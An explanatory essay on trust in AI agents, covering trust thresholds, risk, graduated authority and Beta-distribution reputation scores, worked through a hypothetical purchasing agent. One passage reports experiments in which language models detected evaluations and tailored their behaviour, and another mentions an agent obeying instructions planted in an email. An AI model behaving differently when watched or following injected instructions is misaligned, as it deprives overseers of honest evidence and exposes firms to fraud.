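# Trust in AI agents as a matter of degree and context

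## What it means to trust an agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Most current agents run on a large language model. They can answer e-mail, search a database, place an order or send a payment, and they choose many of the steps themselves. To trust an agent is, roughly, to rely on it for something even though it might fail. Sociologists, economists and philosophers argued about trust between people long before AI agents existed, and since the 1990s computer scientists have tried to represent trust in a form that a machine can store and revise. Most of them treat trust as a matter of degree and as specific to a purpose. For example, a firm may trust an agent enough to let it sort the post but not enough to let it sign a contract.

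### Who trusts whom, and for what

Research on online services, whose users often deal with strangers, provides a useful vocabulary for trust. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) describes trust as a one-way relationship between a trustor, the party that relies, and a trustee, the party relied on. The trustor must be a "thinking entity", but this means only that it can make assessments and decisions from information and past experience. The trustee can be almost anything, from a person or a company to a cryptographic key. By these definitions, an AI agent can be either. It is a trustee when its owner lets it spend money, and a trustor when it accepts another agent's word about a delivery date.

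Trust also has a scope, which is the task or kind of action for which the trustor trusts the trustee. Marsh (2021), in *Pioneers*, a chapter of the textbook *Trust Systems*, borrows an example from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who would trust a schoolteacher she knows to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Philosophers write this as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts it with the two-place form, "A trusts B", which names no particular task. Most philosophers take the three-place form to be more basic, but dissenters argue that a baby trusts its mother without thinking of any particular thing she is to do. They may well be right about babies, but "A trusts B" is too coarse to be much use to a firm that gives a program access to its bank account and has to decide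 on each permission separately.

Trust belongs to the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. It is how well the trustee would actually perform if somebody relied on it within a given scope. Marsh says that people give trust and have trustworthiness, and that he is free to trust an untrustworthy person. For human trustees, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists competence and willingness as clear conditions of trustworthiness, but philosophers still dispute whether the trustee's motive also matters.

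People's trust in an agent often doesn't match how trustworthy it is, and psychologists study this gap. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that people form impressions of AI systems from limited cues, much as they do of one another, so they can distrust a safe system or trust an unsafe one. The review found mixed evidence on whether people trust a system more when they can see its inner workings. Engineers can make an agent more reliable, but people's trust in it depends on what they notice and how they interpret it.

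Reputation is a collective assessment of a trustee, compiled from the reports or ratings of many parties. Jøsang distinguishes it from trust with two sentences, "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation." The second makes sense because the speaker may know something the crowd does not, usually from direct experience, and may give that knowledge more weight than the reputation. Conversely, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that an agent with a high general reputation can still fall short of what one party requires for a high-stakes task.

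### An estimate and a decision

Attempts to quantify trust usually start from a 1988 definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In Jøsang's restatement, trust is the subjective probability with which A expects B to perform an action on which A's welfare depends. The probability is subjective because it depends on what the trustor knows, so two parties with different experience of the same agent can assign different probabilities without either being mistaken.

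Gambetta's own wording, which Marsh quotes at greater length, adds two conditions. The trustor makes the assessment before it can monitor the action, or regardless of whether it could ever monitor it, and the action has to affect what the trustor itself does. The monitoring condition matters a good deal for software. A clerk who checks every payment before it leaves the bank has little need to assess the agent that prepared it. The assessment starts to matter when the clerk checks only one payment in ten, or leaves the agent to work unsupervised.

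Later in the same book, Gambetta wrote that calling someone trustworthy means the probability is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation". Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, quote the passage as an example of what they think is wrong with the whole approach. Whether or not they are right, "high enough" introduces a threshold, which depends on matters that have nothing to do with the trustee.

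Jøsang shows this with the example of a fire drill in which the organisers ask people to abseil from a third-floor window on a rope that looks old and in poor condition. Someone who thinks the rope could break will sensibly refuse. In a real fire, if the rope is the only way out, the same person will probably use it while still thinking it might break. Neither the rope nor the person's opinion of it has changed, but refusing would now mean suffocating or burning instead of staying indoors and looking a little timid.

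Jøsang uses the term "reliability trust" for the opinion of the rope, meaning the trustor's estimate, usually a probability, that the trustee will do what the trustor relies on it to do. The willingness to climb out of the window is "decision trust", meaning willingness to depend on the trustee in a given situation even though things may go badly. Decision trust depends on the stakes (what the trustor gains if the trustee succeeds and loses if it fails), the alternatives, and the trustor's attitude to risk. It also depends on safeguards such as contracts, law enforcement and security mechanisms, which can make a failure less likely or easier to put right.

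In the rope example, a person has low reliability trust but decides to rely on the rope anyway. A person can also have high reliability trust and decide not to rely. Someone who is nearly certain that a rope will hold may still refuse to hang a child from it for a photograph. Jøsang cites a later paper by Falcone and Castelfranchi, who observe that the damage from a failure can be so great that a person will not accept the risk, however unlikely the failure or large the benefit.

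Reliability trust comes in degrees, whereas the other kind, a decision to rely, is normally yes or no. Castelfranchi and Falcone make this point against the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who confined trust to situations where the possible harm outweighs the possible benefit. They call that restriction arbitrary. In their view, any uncertain plan that depends on someone else takes some trust, and the greater the perceived risk, the more trust it takes. Their position suits AI agents better than Deutsch's, since most tasks people give an agent are small.

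Answers to the survey question "do you trust this system?" are hard to interpret for the same reason. Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people said they trusted an AI system and then did not use it, sometimes because they saw the risk as high. They also describe people who rated AI moral advisers as less trustworthy than human ones but shifted their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Somebody who wants to know whether staff will let an agent pay a bill should probably watch whether they do, rather than ask whether they trust it.

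Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" here, because they hold that real trust is a relationship between people. Annette Baier held that it involves counting on another's goodwill, and Katherine Hawley held that it involves a commitment on the other's part. Hawley's example is a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone may come to rely on the leftovers, but has no grounds for feeling betrayed when there are none, because the colleague never promised anything. If trust requires goodwill or commitment, then people merely rely on today's AI agents, as they rely on chairs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more permissive view from Paul Faulkner, who allows a "predictive" kind of trust that consists of reliance plus a belief that the other party will come through. Reliability trust and decision trust require no more than that. Readers who prefer the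 word "reliance" can substitute it throughout, but it is just as hard to determine how much evidence justifies how much reliance.

The economist Oliver Williamson worried instead that in commerce the notion of trust adds nothing to the familiar ones of reliability, utility and risk. This is close to correct for decision trust, which more or less consists of those three things. Jøsang replies that economic models of risk do not show how to build a system that collects evidence about strangers and turns it into an estimate, and that people who deal with strangers online lack such systems.

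### Why the matter is pressing now

That lack has become more awkward as agents have begun to deal with one another. In June 2026 the card network Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents transact with one another, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). Its product Agent Pay for Machines, from the same month, lets a business issue credentials to its agents, define what they may buy and how much they may spend, and have those limits enforced at the moment of payment. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within similar limits.

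Transaction volumes are still small. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive told investors the market was in its "early days", although transactions were rising week on week. Public money is also going into the problem. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from the British research funding agency ARIA, sets out plans for tools that would let agents negotiate and enforce agreements with one another without an intermediary.

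A credential shows that an agent is entitled to pay, but not that it will pay the right invoice. A spending limit caps the loss from a mistake but doesn't make mistakes less likely. In Jøsang's terms, these controls can raise decision trust without raising reliability trust, just as a mattress under the window would make people more willing to use the rope without making the rope any stronger.

People in the payments industry already sort tasks in this way. *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (Rai, 2026) reports a prediction that Nirav Kamdar, the chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, made at a conference in October 2026. He said that utility bills and subscription renewals would be among the early uses of agents that make payments, because "the risk is low, friction is high". Since a mistake with a utility bill doesn't cost much, his prediction doesn't require agents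 to be better at paying these bills than at other tasks.

### A purchasing agent

A hypothetical manufacturing firm uses a purchasing agent to deal with its suppliers. The agent drafts replies to suppliers' emails, pays routine invoices, and changes the bank details that the firm keeps on file for its suppliers. So far it has paid 98 invoices correctly and 2 wrongly, and it has changed bank details 8 times, correctly each time.

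| Task | Record so far | What a mistake would do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies to suppliers | No count | Waste a few minutes, if someone reads the draft before it goes out |
| Paying routine invoices | 98 correct, 2 wrong | Send one payment astray, which the firm can often recover |
| Changing suppliers' bank details | 8 correct, none wrong | Send every later payment to the wrong account until someone notices |

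Suppose three people at a firm are asked whether they trust its AI agent. The office manager says yes, and has used its drafts for months. The accounts clerk trusts it with routine invoices but still checks the large ones. The head of finance says no, and will not let it change bank details unless a person confirms the change. Their answers are consistent because each has a different task in mind. Averaging them into one level of trust would help nobody, and would hide whether the agent can be trusted to change bank details, which is what the head of finance needs to know.

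She has two reasons to refuse, even though the agent has never made a mistake with bank details and has made two with invoices. First, a single bad change could divert months of payments, and a thief who receives them is unlikely to send them back. Second, eight successes are not many, and an agent that fails fairly often could produce eight in a row by luck. A longer record would provide more evidence but wouldn't reduce the damage from a bad change. Requiring someone to phone the supplier before any new account goes live would limit that damage immediately, even if the agent were no more reliable.

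The answer also depends on who is asking. A supplier relies on the agent too, mainly to pay on time and in full. If one of the two wrong payments was a short payment to that supplier, the supplier will reasonably trust the agent less than the firm does. If suppliers pooled their experience in a shared rating, the agent would probably have a good reputation, but one based almost entirely on paying invoices. A newcomer could learn little from that rating about how the agent handles bank details.

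The same person may trust an agent with a task in one situation but not in another. On an ordinary day, a firm's head of finance has no reason to let the agent change an account number unattended, since a clerk can do it by the afternoon. But if the office is closed and a supplier will hold back a part the factory needs by morning unless the firm pays into a new account tonight, she might let the agent go ahead, because stopping the production line is expensive.

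The comparison with the rope needs care here, because a fire in the building does not weaken the rope, so the estimate of its strength can stay the same while the decision changes. An urgent request to pay into a new account, arriving when nobody is there to check it, is just what a fraudster would send. The urgency makes refusing more harmful, but it also makes it more likely that the request is false and that the agent will get this change wrong by acting on it. She would have to revise her estimate before deciding, and eight ordinary changes may be very little evidence about this one.

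## When a degree of trust is enough to act on

The head of finance has an estimate of how reliable the purchasing agent is, and she has to use it to decide whether to give the agent permission. The simplest way is to treat reliance as a bet. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a 1981–82 paper, the sociologist James Coleman argued that someone deciding whether to trust weighs the chance of winning, the possible win and the possible loss, as a gambler does. Together these determine a trust threshold, the lowest reliability trust at which relying on the trustee is acceptable in a given situation.

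### The break-even point

Let p be the trustor's estimate of the probability that the trustee will succeed. Let G be what the trustor gains if the trustee succeeds and L what the trustor loses if it fails, both compared with not relying on it at all. The average result of relying is then

pG − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's version of the rule, which is to rely if

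p / (1 − p) > L / G.

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > L / (G + L).

Harvey James's *On the Reliability of Trusting* (2001) restates the rule from Coleman's *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). The rule suits a trustor who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result.

People tend to know what they could lose better than what they could gain, as one of Coleman's examples shows. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship until it had £200,000. A manager at the bank arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract. He knew he could lose £200,000, but he could only guess at the gain, which was future business with the shipowner. If he guessed £10,000, for example, his threshold was 200,000/210,000, or about 0.95.

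Suppose a good draft from the purchasing agent saves £1 of somebody's time and a bad one wastes £1. A correctly paid invoice saves £5 of the clerk's time, and a wrong payment costs £95 on average, after the firm has recovered what it can. A correct change of bank details also saves £5, but a wrong one costs £4,995.

| Task | Gain | Loss | Threshold | Estimate for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
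| Drafting replies | £1 | £1 | 0.5 | No count |
| Paying routine invoices | £5 | £95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Changing bank details | £5 | £4,995 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

The estimates add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the agent's record, a common way to avoid drawing strong conclusions from a few cases. Its 98 correct payments out of 100 become 99 out of 102, and its 8 correct bank-detail changes out of 8 become 9 out of 10. By these estimates, the agent is reliable enough to pay invoices but far from reliable enough to change bank details. Nobody has counted its good and bad drafts, but drafts only need to be right more often than wrong, and the office manager would have noticed by now if they weren't.

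The thresholds are easier to understand as the number of successes needed to offset one failure. If each correct payment is worth £5 and a mistake costs £95, it takes 19 correct payments to offset one mistake, so the agent has to be right more than 19 times in 20. It takes 999 correct changes of bank details to offset one bad change.

G is a comparison with not relying, so it depends on what would happen otherwise. On the evening when the office is closed and a supplier wants to be paid into a new account, stopping the production line might cost £20,000. A correct change would then be worth £20,000, and the threshold would fall from 0.999 to 0.2. But the head of finance would also have to lower her estimate of p to allow for fraud.

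She can also use the rule in reverse, to find the largest loss she should accept from an agent of known reliability. That loss is G × p/(1 − p). For invoices, p is 99/102, so p/(1 − p) is 99/3, or 33. With £5 to gain, the largest acceptable loss is £165.

Coleman thought the threshold also explains when people look for more information. They want to push their estimate well above or below it so that they can be sure of the decision. The agent's estimate for invoices is close to the threshold, since three more wrong payments in a row would lower it to 0.943, so it makes sense for the firm to count payments carefully. More information about the drafts probably wouldn't change the decision.

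All three quantities are the trustor's own estimates, and other people can influence them. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes persuade people to see the costs of recruiting friends and family as benefits. Joining is then rational by Coleman's rule. A firm that takes its figure for G from the company selling the agent may be influenced in a similar way.

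### Trust and risk

Ketil Stølen, in *Uncertainty, Subjectivity, Trust and Risk*, rejects two views of how trust relates to risk. The first is that they are inversely related, so that a highly trusted agent is a low-risk one. Jøsang and Lo Presti (2004), in *Analysing the Relationship between Risk and Trust*, report that the trust systems of the time which considered risk all accepted some form of this view. The second is that trust is a willingness to accept risk and therefore grows in proportion to it. Stølen had earlier written a paper on the subject with Bjørnar Solhaug and Dag Elgesem, *Why trust is not proportional to risk* (2007).

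He argues that risk depends on both the probability of harm and its size, whereas trust is an estimate of probability alone. People who treat trust and risk as opposites forget the size of the harm. For example, the purchasing agent has a 0.9 chance of getting a change of bank details right, and its mistakes lose the firm about £500 per change on average. A new agent that gets only half its drafts right loses the firm an average of 50p per draft. The firm trusts the new agent much less, but takes about a thousandth of the risk when it uses it.

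Equating trust with accepting risk leaves out the probability that the agent will succeed. A firm that lets an agent handle a £20,000 payment may trust it a great deal, but it may also be careless or have no alternative. In Stølen's account, a level of trust only determines which stakes are acceptable, and only if the estimate of the agent's success rate is right. If the agent's true success rate with invoices were 0.9, the firm would be accepting losses of up to £165 when it should accept no more than £45.

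Raising the stakes can also lower the probability. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, describe someone organising a protest group under a repressive government. She could go to prison if a member betrays her, so she needs people she can trust. But the members face the same danger, which gives them more reason to let her down, and government agents have a reason to pose as members. Likewise, a thief will put more effort into diverting a £50,000 payment than a £50 one. An agent's record with small invoices therefore probably overstates how well it would handle large ones, so when the firm puts a larger L into the formula, it should also revise p.

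### How much the trustor can afford to lose

The break-even rule sets the same threshold for a rich firm and a poor one. Jøsang and Lo Presti point out that people don't put all their money into every bet with a positive expected gain, and that how much they can afford to lose also matters. They therefore add the share of the trustor's capital at risk, written F here. They express the gain as g, a multiple of the amount staked, which equals G/L if a failure loses the whole stake.

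For any combination of p and g, a trustor will put at most a certain share of its capital at risk. Plotted over all the combinations, these maximum shares form what Jøsang and Lo Presti call a decision surface. The trustor accepts any transaction that lies below the surface and rejects any that lies above it. Their example of such a surface is

F = p^(λ/g),

where λ is a number of at least 1 that stands for the trustor's aversion to risk. Solving for p gives the cut-off probability for a transaction, F^(g/λ), which rises with the share of capital at risk.

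Suppose a firm stands to gain £5 or lose £95 on an invoice, and λ is 5. A firm with £9,500 in the bank risks 1% of its capital, so the cut-off is 0.953. A firm with only £190 risks half its capital, so the cut-off is 0.993. The agent's 0.97 is good enough for the richer firm but not for the poorer one, even though the invoice and the agent are the same.

Jøsang and Lo Presti also use the surface to put decision trust on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 at the cut-off. Above the cut-off, they divide the agent's margin by the distance from the cut-off to 1. Below it, they divide the shortfall by the cut-off itself. The agent scores 0.38 with the richer firm. With the poorer one it scores −0.02, just below the cut-off, even though it fails about four times as often as that firm can accept. The scale makes bad shortfalls look tiny when cut-offs are close to 1, as they are for most tasks with serious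 stakes.

Another flaw in the example surface is that it can set the cut-off too low. With λ at 1 instead of 5, the richer firm's cut-off drops to 0.78, well below the break-even point of 0.95, so the firm would accept invoices that lose it money on average. Jøsang and Lo Presti offer the formula only as an illustration and expect every trustor's surface to differ. They also had no experimental data to guide the choice of a decision-trust scale. A firm using the method would have to choose its own λ and should probably apply the break-even rule as well.

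### Damage that is intolerable at any probability

Castelfranchi and Falcone's point about intolerable damage conflicts with the break-even rule. Under that rule, any finite loss is worth risking at some probability of success below 1. If a mistake would cost £10 million and a success would bring £5, the threshold is 0.9999995. If a success would also bring £10 million, the threshold is 0.5. Someone who finds a £10 million loss intolerable would refuse to rely on the agent in both cases, even if it met the threshold.

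One possible repair is to make L infinite. The threshold then becomes 1, which no agent can reach. But almost every option, including leaving the job to a clerk, carries some tiny chance of disaster. If both options carry a chance of infinite loss, the formula can't compare them.

It works better to cap the loss separately, so that the trustor relies only if p exceeds L/(G + L) and L is also below some fixed maximum, whatever p and G are. ITU's *Trust in ICT 2017* (2017) describes trust policies for computer systems that use both an expected loss and a "Maximum Allowable Loss". The decision surface also contains a cap, because when F is 1 the cut-off is also 1, so no gain is large enough to justify staking everything. People do keep all their savings in one bank, though, which Jøsang and Lo Presti attribute to the lack of a safer option that is readily available.

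The firm can't determine where to set the cap from evidence about the agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish the ratio of benefit to risk, which determines whether a decision is rational, from personal acceptance of risk, which makes the same degree of trust enough for one individual and too little for another. The cap depends on the firm's own acceptance of risk, or on society's where the damage would fall on the public. The cap is crude because a possible loss £1 below it is weighed against the benefit as usual, while one £1 above it rules the task out. It also gives no guidance when refusing the task could be ruinous too, and the trustor then has to go back to comparing probabilities.

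### Lowering the threshold

James complains that Coleman's model stops when the trustor decides not to trust. In practice a trustor can monitor, insure, sanction or go to court. Jøsang and Lo Presti cite a similar list from a 1999 paper by Povey, who suggests that after a negative decision a trustor can add countermeasures, defer the risk, or reassess its trust with better measurements. One of Coleman's examples includes a countermeasure. A farmer whose baler had broken needed his hay in before the rain, and a second farmer, who had never met him, brought a baler over and did the job. The second farmer risked an afternoon's work but kept the risk to his machine low by operating it himself.

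The effect of a check on the threshold is easy to work out. Suppose that checking costs k each time and catches a share c of the trustee's failures before they do any harm. A success then brings G − k, a failure costs (1 − c)L + k on average, and the threshold becomes

((1 − c)L + k) / ((1 − c)L + G).

Suppose a phone call to the supplier costs £1 of staff time and catches 99 out of 100 bad changes of bank details. The threshold for letting the agent prepare these changes then falls from 0.999 to 0.927, which is still above the agent's estimate of 0.90. Suppose the firm also sends a small first payment to every new account and waits for the supplier to confirm it. If this halves the loss from the bad changes that the call misses, the threshold falls to 0.867 and the agent qualifies. But if the call cost £5, as much as the agent saves, the threshold would be 1 and the firm might as well let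 the clerk do the job.

In James's model, monitoring also improves behaviour, because an employer can sack a worker caught shirking and withhold the wages. A purchasing agent has no wages to lose, so checking its work mostly catches mistakes instead of deterring them. But Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models tailored their behaviour to an evaluation. An agent's good record under supervision may therefore be a poor guide to how it works unsupervised.

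Being able to undo a mistake lowers L directly. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email or deleting a database, than on easily reversed ones, such as drafting the email or flagging a database entry. They also suggest that an agent, or in practice whoever stands behind it, should post a bond before starting work and forfeit it if the agent loses a dispute over the result. The bond could compensate the trustor and would give the agent's owner a reason to keep the agent reliable.

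Insurance also lowers the threshold, but the firm has to pay for it. Suppose an insurer covers £75 of the £95 loss on a wrong payment and charges £2.50 per invoice. The firm now gains £2.50 from a success and loses £22.50 from a failure, so the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.9. At the agent's current reliability, the firm earns about £0.30 less per invoice than it would without cover. A firm with plenty of money has little reason to buy the insurance, but a firm down to its last £190 probably should. Someone still has to judge how reliable the agent is, because the insurer needs an estimate of p to set its premium.

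### Graduated authority

Most of these measures lead to something between refusal and full permission, although *Can We See It?*, a textbook chapter, describes the decision to trust as a plain yes or no once trust has crossed a threshold. Jøsang and Lo Presti reproduce a 1998 grid by Manchala that sets the cost of a transaction against the trustee's history. Cheap transactions with reliable partners fall into a "trust zone", and outside it the trustor verifies every transaction instead of refusing it. In *A Formal Model for Trust Lifecycle Management*, Wagealla, Carbone and colleagues describe a scheme in which the decision can also be to ask for more information.

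Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents under the name "graduated authority". A low-trust agent works under transaction value caps and mandatory oversight, while a high-reputation agent works with minimal intervention. They do not say how high the caps should be, but the break-even rule can be used to calculate them. With £5 to gain from each task, the caps would be as follows.

| Estimated reliability | Largest acceptable loss |
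|---|---|
| 0.5 | £5 |
| 0.9 | £45 |
| 0.97 (99/102) | £165 |
| 0.99 | £495 |
| 0.999 | £4,995 |

The firm could let the agent pay an invoice without approval when no more than £165 is at risk, have the clerk approve anything larger, and allow the agent only to propose changes to bank details. The firm would also need a daily limit, because the formula deals with one decision at a time, and a single misleading email could set off fifty wrong payments in an afternoon, all below the cap.

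Permissions can vary in duration as well as size. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant access only when the agent needs it and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. If an agent's reputation fell suddenly, the system would withdraw its permissions automatically. They also worry that competition will push agents to skip expensive checks, so they propose "safety floors", which are mandatory verification steps for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions.

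Mandatory oversight helps only if the overseer is attentive. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for approval start to approve them by habit. In the formula for checking, c then falls while k stays much the same, so the threshold rises again without anyone noticing. A clerk who carefully checks five large payments a day may well protect the firm better than one who clicks through two hundred.

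Tomašev and colleagues base the decision to delegate on reputation and trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is a private threshold that the delegator, the party handing over the task, sets for the context. Confusingly, they also define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the agent can do the task properly. Jøsang calls this belief reliability trust, and it has to reach the threshold before the delegator hands over the task.

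The division makes good sense. Suppose a public register gives an agent a success rate of 0.97 with invoices. A firm that would lose £95 from a mistake can hire it, while a firm that would lose £500 needs a rate of 0.99 and should turn it down. The register could not decide for either firm, because it does not contain their gains and losses. It may also be a poor guide to reliability, since an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues note.

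### Whether the word "trust" adds anything

Williamson, whom Castelfranchi and Falcone quote at length, calls calculative trust "a contradiction in terms" and would keep the word "trust" for special relations between family, friends and lovers. His complaint applies fully to the break-even rule, which contains a probability, a gain and a loss but no separate term for trust. He also thinks that using the word in commerce does harm, because friendly language misleads the innocent and so favours the cynics. Buyers of AI agents described as "trusted" could find that warning useful.

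Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability, but they reply that the probability has to be based on something. In one of Coleman's cases, a boy assaults a girl who has let him walk her home. Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine her father making enquiries beforehand. He would ask his son what the boy is like, how he was brought up and whether he is decent, rather than how probable an assault is. They say that Coleman stresses the value of information, but that his theory can't explain why the boy's morals are relevant and the colour of his car is not.

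An AI agent's accuracy rate doesn't show why it makes mistakes or how much worse it will do under attack. Two agents might each pay 97% of invoices correctly. One sometimes misreads poor scans and needs better ones. The other sometimes obeys instructions that a stranger has put in an email. It needs limits on whose instructions it will follow, and it will do much worse once a thief targets it.

Williamson could accept all of that and call it a better model of risk. He seems to be right about the decision rule, which works just as well without any mention of trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone are right that a probability alone is a poor basis for predicting what an agent will do next or for deciding how to improve it, whether or not we call the missing information "trust".

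### Trust without calculation

Many philosophers object that the betting model leaves out what is distinctive about trust. Nickel and Vaesen trace that model back to Thomas Hobbes and contrast it with two other families of views. In the first, people who trust rely on others out of habit or for social or moral reasons, instead of calculating the odds. In the second, trusting someone means having a moral expectation of them that they are responsible for fulfilling.

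Nickel and Vaesen illustrate the difference with a client hiring a dredging company. The client could estimate the risk of contamination itself, or it could count on the company to do the job competently because the company has a reputation to protect and answers to regulators. The more the client investigates, supervises and insures, the less it needs to trust the company. On this view, a firm that works out a threshold for every task doesn't really trust its AI agent.

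This is often right as a description of trust between people, and someone who checked a friend's every promise might lose the friend. Checking a purchasing agent's work carries no such risk, so the main drawback of calculating is the time it takes. For small tasks, that time may be worth more than what is at stake. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip the procedure. The office manager who uses the agent's drafts without considering the odds is therefore acting sensibly, even by the standards of the betting model.

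A moral expectation makes more sense when the firm directs it at the company that built or sold the agent, because that company can make promises and the firm can hold it to them. Doing so may bring compensation after a failure and encourage the company to take more care, but the firm still has to decide how large a payment the agent may make alone.

A richer account of trust also has to distinguish trusting well from being lucky. Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, describes an inspector who relies on a museum curator with a spotless record. The curator could easily have betrayed him, and decides not to by tossing a coin. The inspector trusted competently, but his trust succeeded because of the coin. Carter's examples of trusting badly include failing to appreciate how much harm a betrayal would do or how much the other party would gain from it. He is writing about trust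 between people, but the point also applies to software. If a head of finance let an agent change bank details unattended and it got eight changes right, her trust would have succeeded each time, but she would still have trusted badly if she had never considered what an error in the ninth could cost.

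## Evidence, and how much of it there is

The break-even rule compares a threshold with a single number for the agent's reliability, which can't show how much evidence lies behind it. The purchasing agent's success rate is 98% for invoices and 100% for changes of bank details, so using that number would make the agent look better at the task it has done eight times than at the one it has done a hundred times. The auction site eBay used a different number, which Jøsang describes as positive ratings minus negative ones. The agent would score 96 for invoices and 8 for bank details, so the longer record counts for more. But an agent with 196 correct payments and 100 wrong ones would also score 96.

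The earlier estimates of 0.97 and 0.90, which count one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each task, put the two tasks in a more sensible order. But a different agent that got 899 of 998 changes of bank details right would also get 0.90. The firm would have a lot of evidence about that agent, and could expect it to get about one change in ten wrong. It has far less evidence about its own agent, which could be almost perfect or could fail one time in five.

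### A curve instead of a number

Statisticians treat the agent's true reliability, p, as an unknown quantity and work out how plausible each possible value is. If p were the true value, any particular sequence of r successes and s failures would have the probability

p^r × (1 − p)^s.

Suppose someone begins by treating every value of p as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. By Bayes' theorem, the plausibility of each value after the evidence is proportional to this expression. The resulting curve is a Beta distribution, and its average is

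(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The imaginary success and failure are therefore what the uniform prior contributes.

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses this curve to score traders in online markets. In its example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of 8/10, or 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail call 0.8 the most likely value, but it is the average. The most likely value is where the curve peaks, at 7/8, or 0.875. For a flawless record, however short, the peak is at 1, so anyone who relied on the most likely value would conclude that the purchasing agent never gets bank details wrong.

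The curves for the agent's two tasks have very different widths.

| | Invoices | Bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 98 of 100 | 8 of 8 |
| Average of the curve | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Probability that reliability is below 0.8 | Under 0.1% | 13% |
| Probability that it is above 0.95 | 89% | 37% |
| Probability that it is above 0.999 | Under 0.1% | 0.9% |

The last row shows that the agent is more likely to be extremely reliable at the task with the lower average. This is because two wrong payments in a hundred almost rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, while eight changes without an error leave it possible.

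Jøsang and Ismail also allow for results that are partly good and partly bad. A payment that reaches the right supplier a day late could count as half a success and half a failure. Their system can also give more weight to valuable transactions, so that hundreds of trivial successes don't dominate the record. This is useful in a market where traders might build a reputation on cheap goods, but it distorts the measure of evidence. If the firm counted one £50,000 payment as a hundred successes, the curve would become much narrower, although the agent had made only one more payment.

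### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, which Jøsang set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, condenses a probability curve into an "opinion" made up of four numbers, which are easier to read before approving a payment. Belief (b) is the share of the trustor's judgement committed to success on the evidence, disbelief (d) is the share committed to failure, and uncertainty (u) is the share left uncommitted for lack of evidence. These three add up to 1. The base rate (a) is the probability of success the trustor would assign with no evidence.

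For a record of r successes and s failures, the opinion is

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

To get a single probability, the trustor multiplies the uncertainty u by the base rate a and adds the belief b, which gives b + au. With a base rate of one half, this equals the mean of the Beta distribution.

| Task | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
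| Drafting replies (no count) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Paying invoices | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Changing bank details | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Jøsang draws opinions as points in a triangle. The bottom edge runs from complete disbelief on the left to complete belief on the right, and the top corner is complete uncertainty. An agent with no record starts at the top. Evidence moves its point down, to the right if the agent does well and to the left if it does badly. The invoice opinion lies almost in the bottom right corner, and the bank-detail opinion lies a fifth of the way up the right-hand side. To find the probability, one draws a line from the top corner to the base rate on the bottom edge, then a parallel line through the opinion. The second line meets the bottom edge at the probability.

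The opinion triangle separates two states that a single probability of 0.5 would merge. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) writes an opinion as (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) and contrasts (0, 0, 1), which comes from no evidence, with (0.5, 0.5, 0), which would take an infinite amount of evenly split evidence. A firm might reasonably give an agent with no track record a trial, but it already knows that an agent with the second opinion fails half the time.

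For a firm that keeps counts, an opinion adds no information to the counts and the base rate. The uncertainty figure is also cruder than the curve, because it depends only on the number of trials. An agent with 50 successes in 100 has the same uncertainty as one with 98 in 100, although its curve is about three times as wide. An uncertainty of 0.02 is twenty times the failure rate that the firm can accept for unattended changes of bank details, so it isn't negligible.

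### What a high threshold costs

The Beta curve also shows how long a clean record has to be before it justifies a given level of trust. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the agent's reliability exceeds some value p* is

1 − p*^(n + 1).

To be 95% sure that the agent is above the threshold, the firm needs this expression to reach 0.95. The table compares that standard with the weaker one, which requires only that the curve's average reach the threshold.

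| Task | Threshold | Clean runs for the average to reach it | Clean runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Bank details, with a phone call and a small test payment | 0.867 | 6 | 20 |
| Paying invoices | 0.95 | 18 | 58 |
| Bank details, unattended | 0.999 | 998 | 2,994 |

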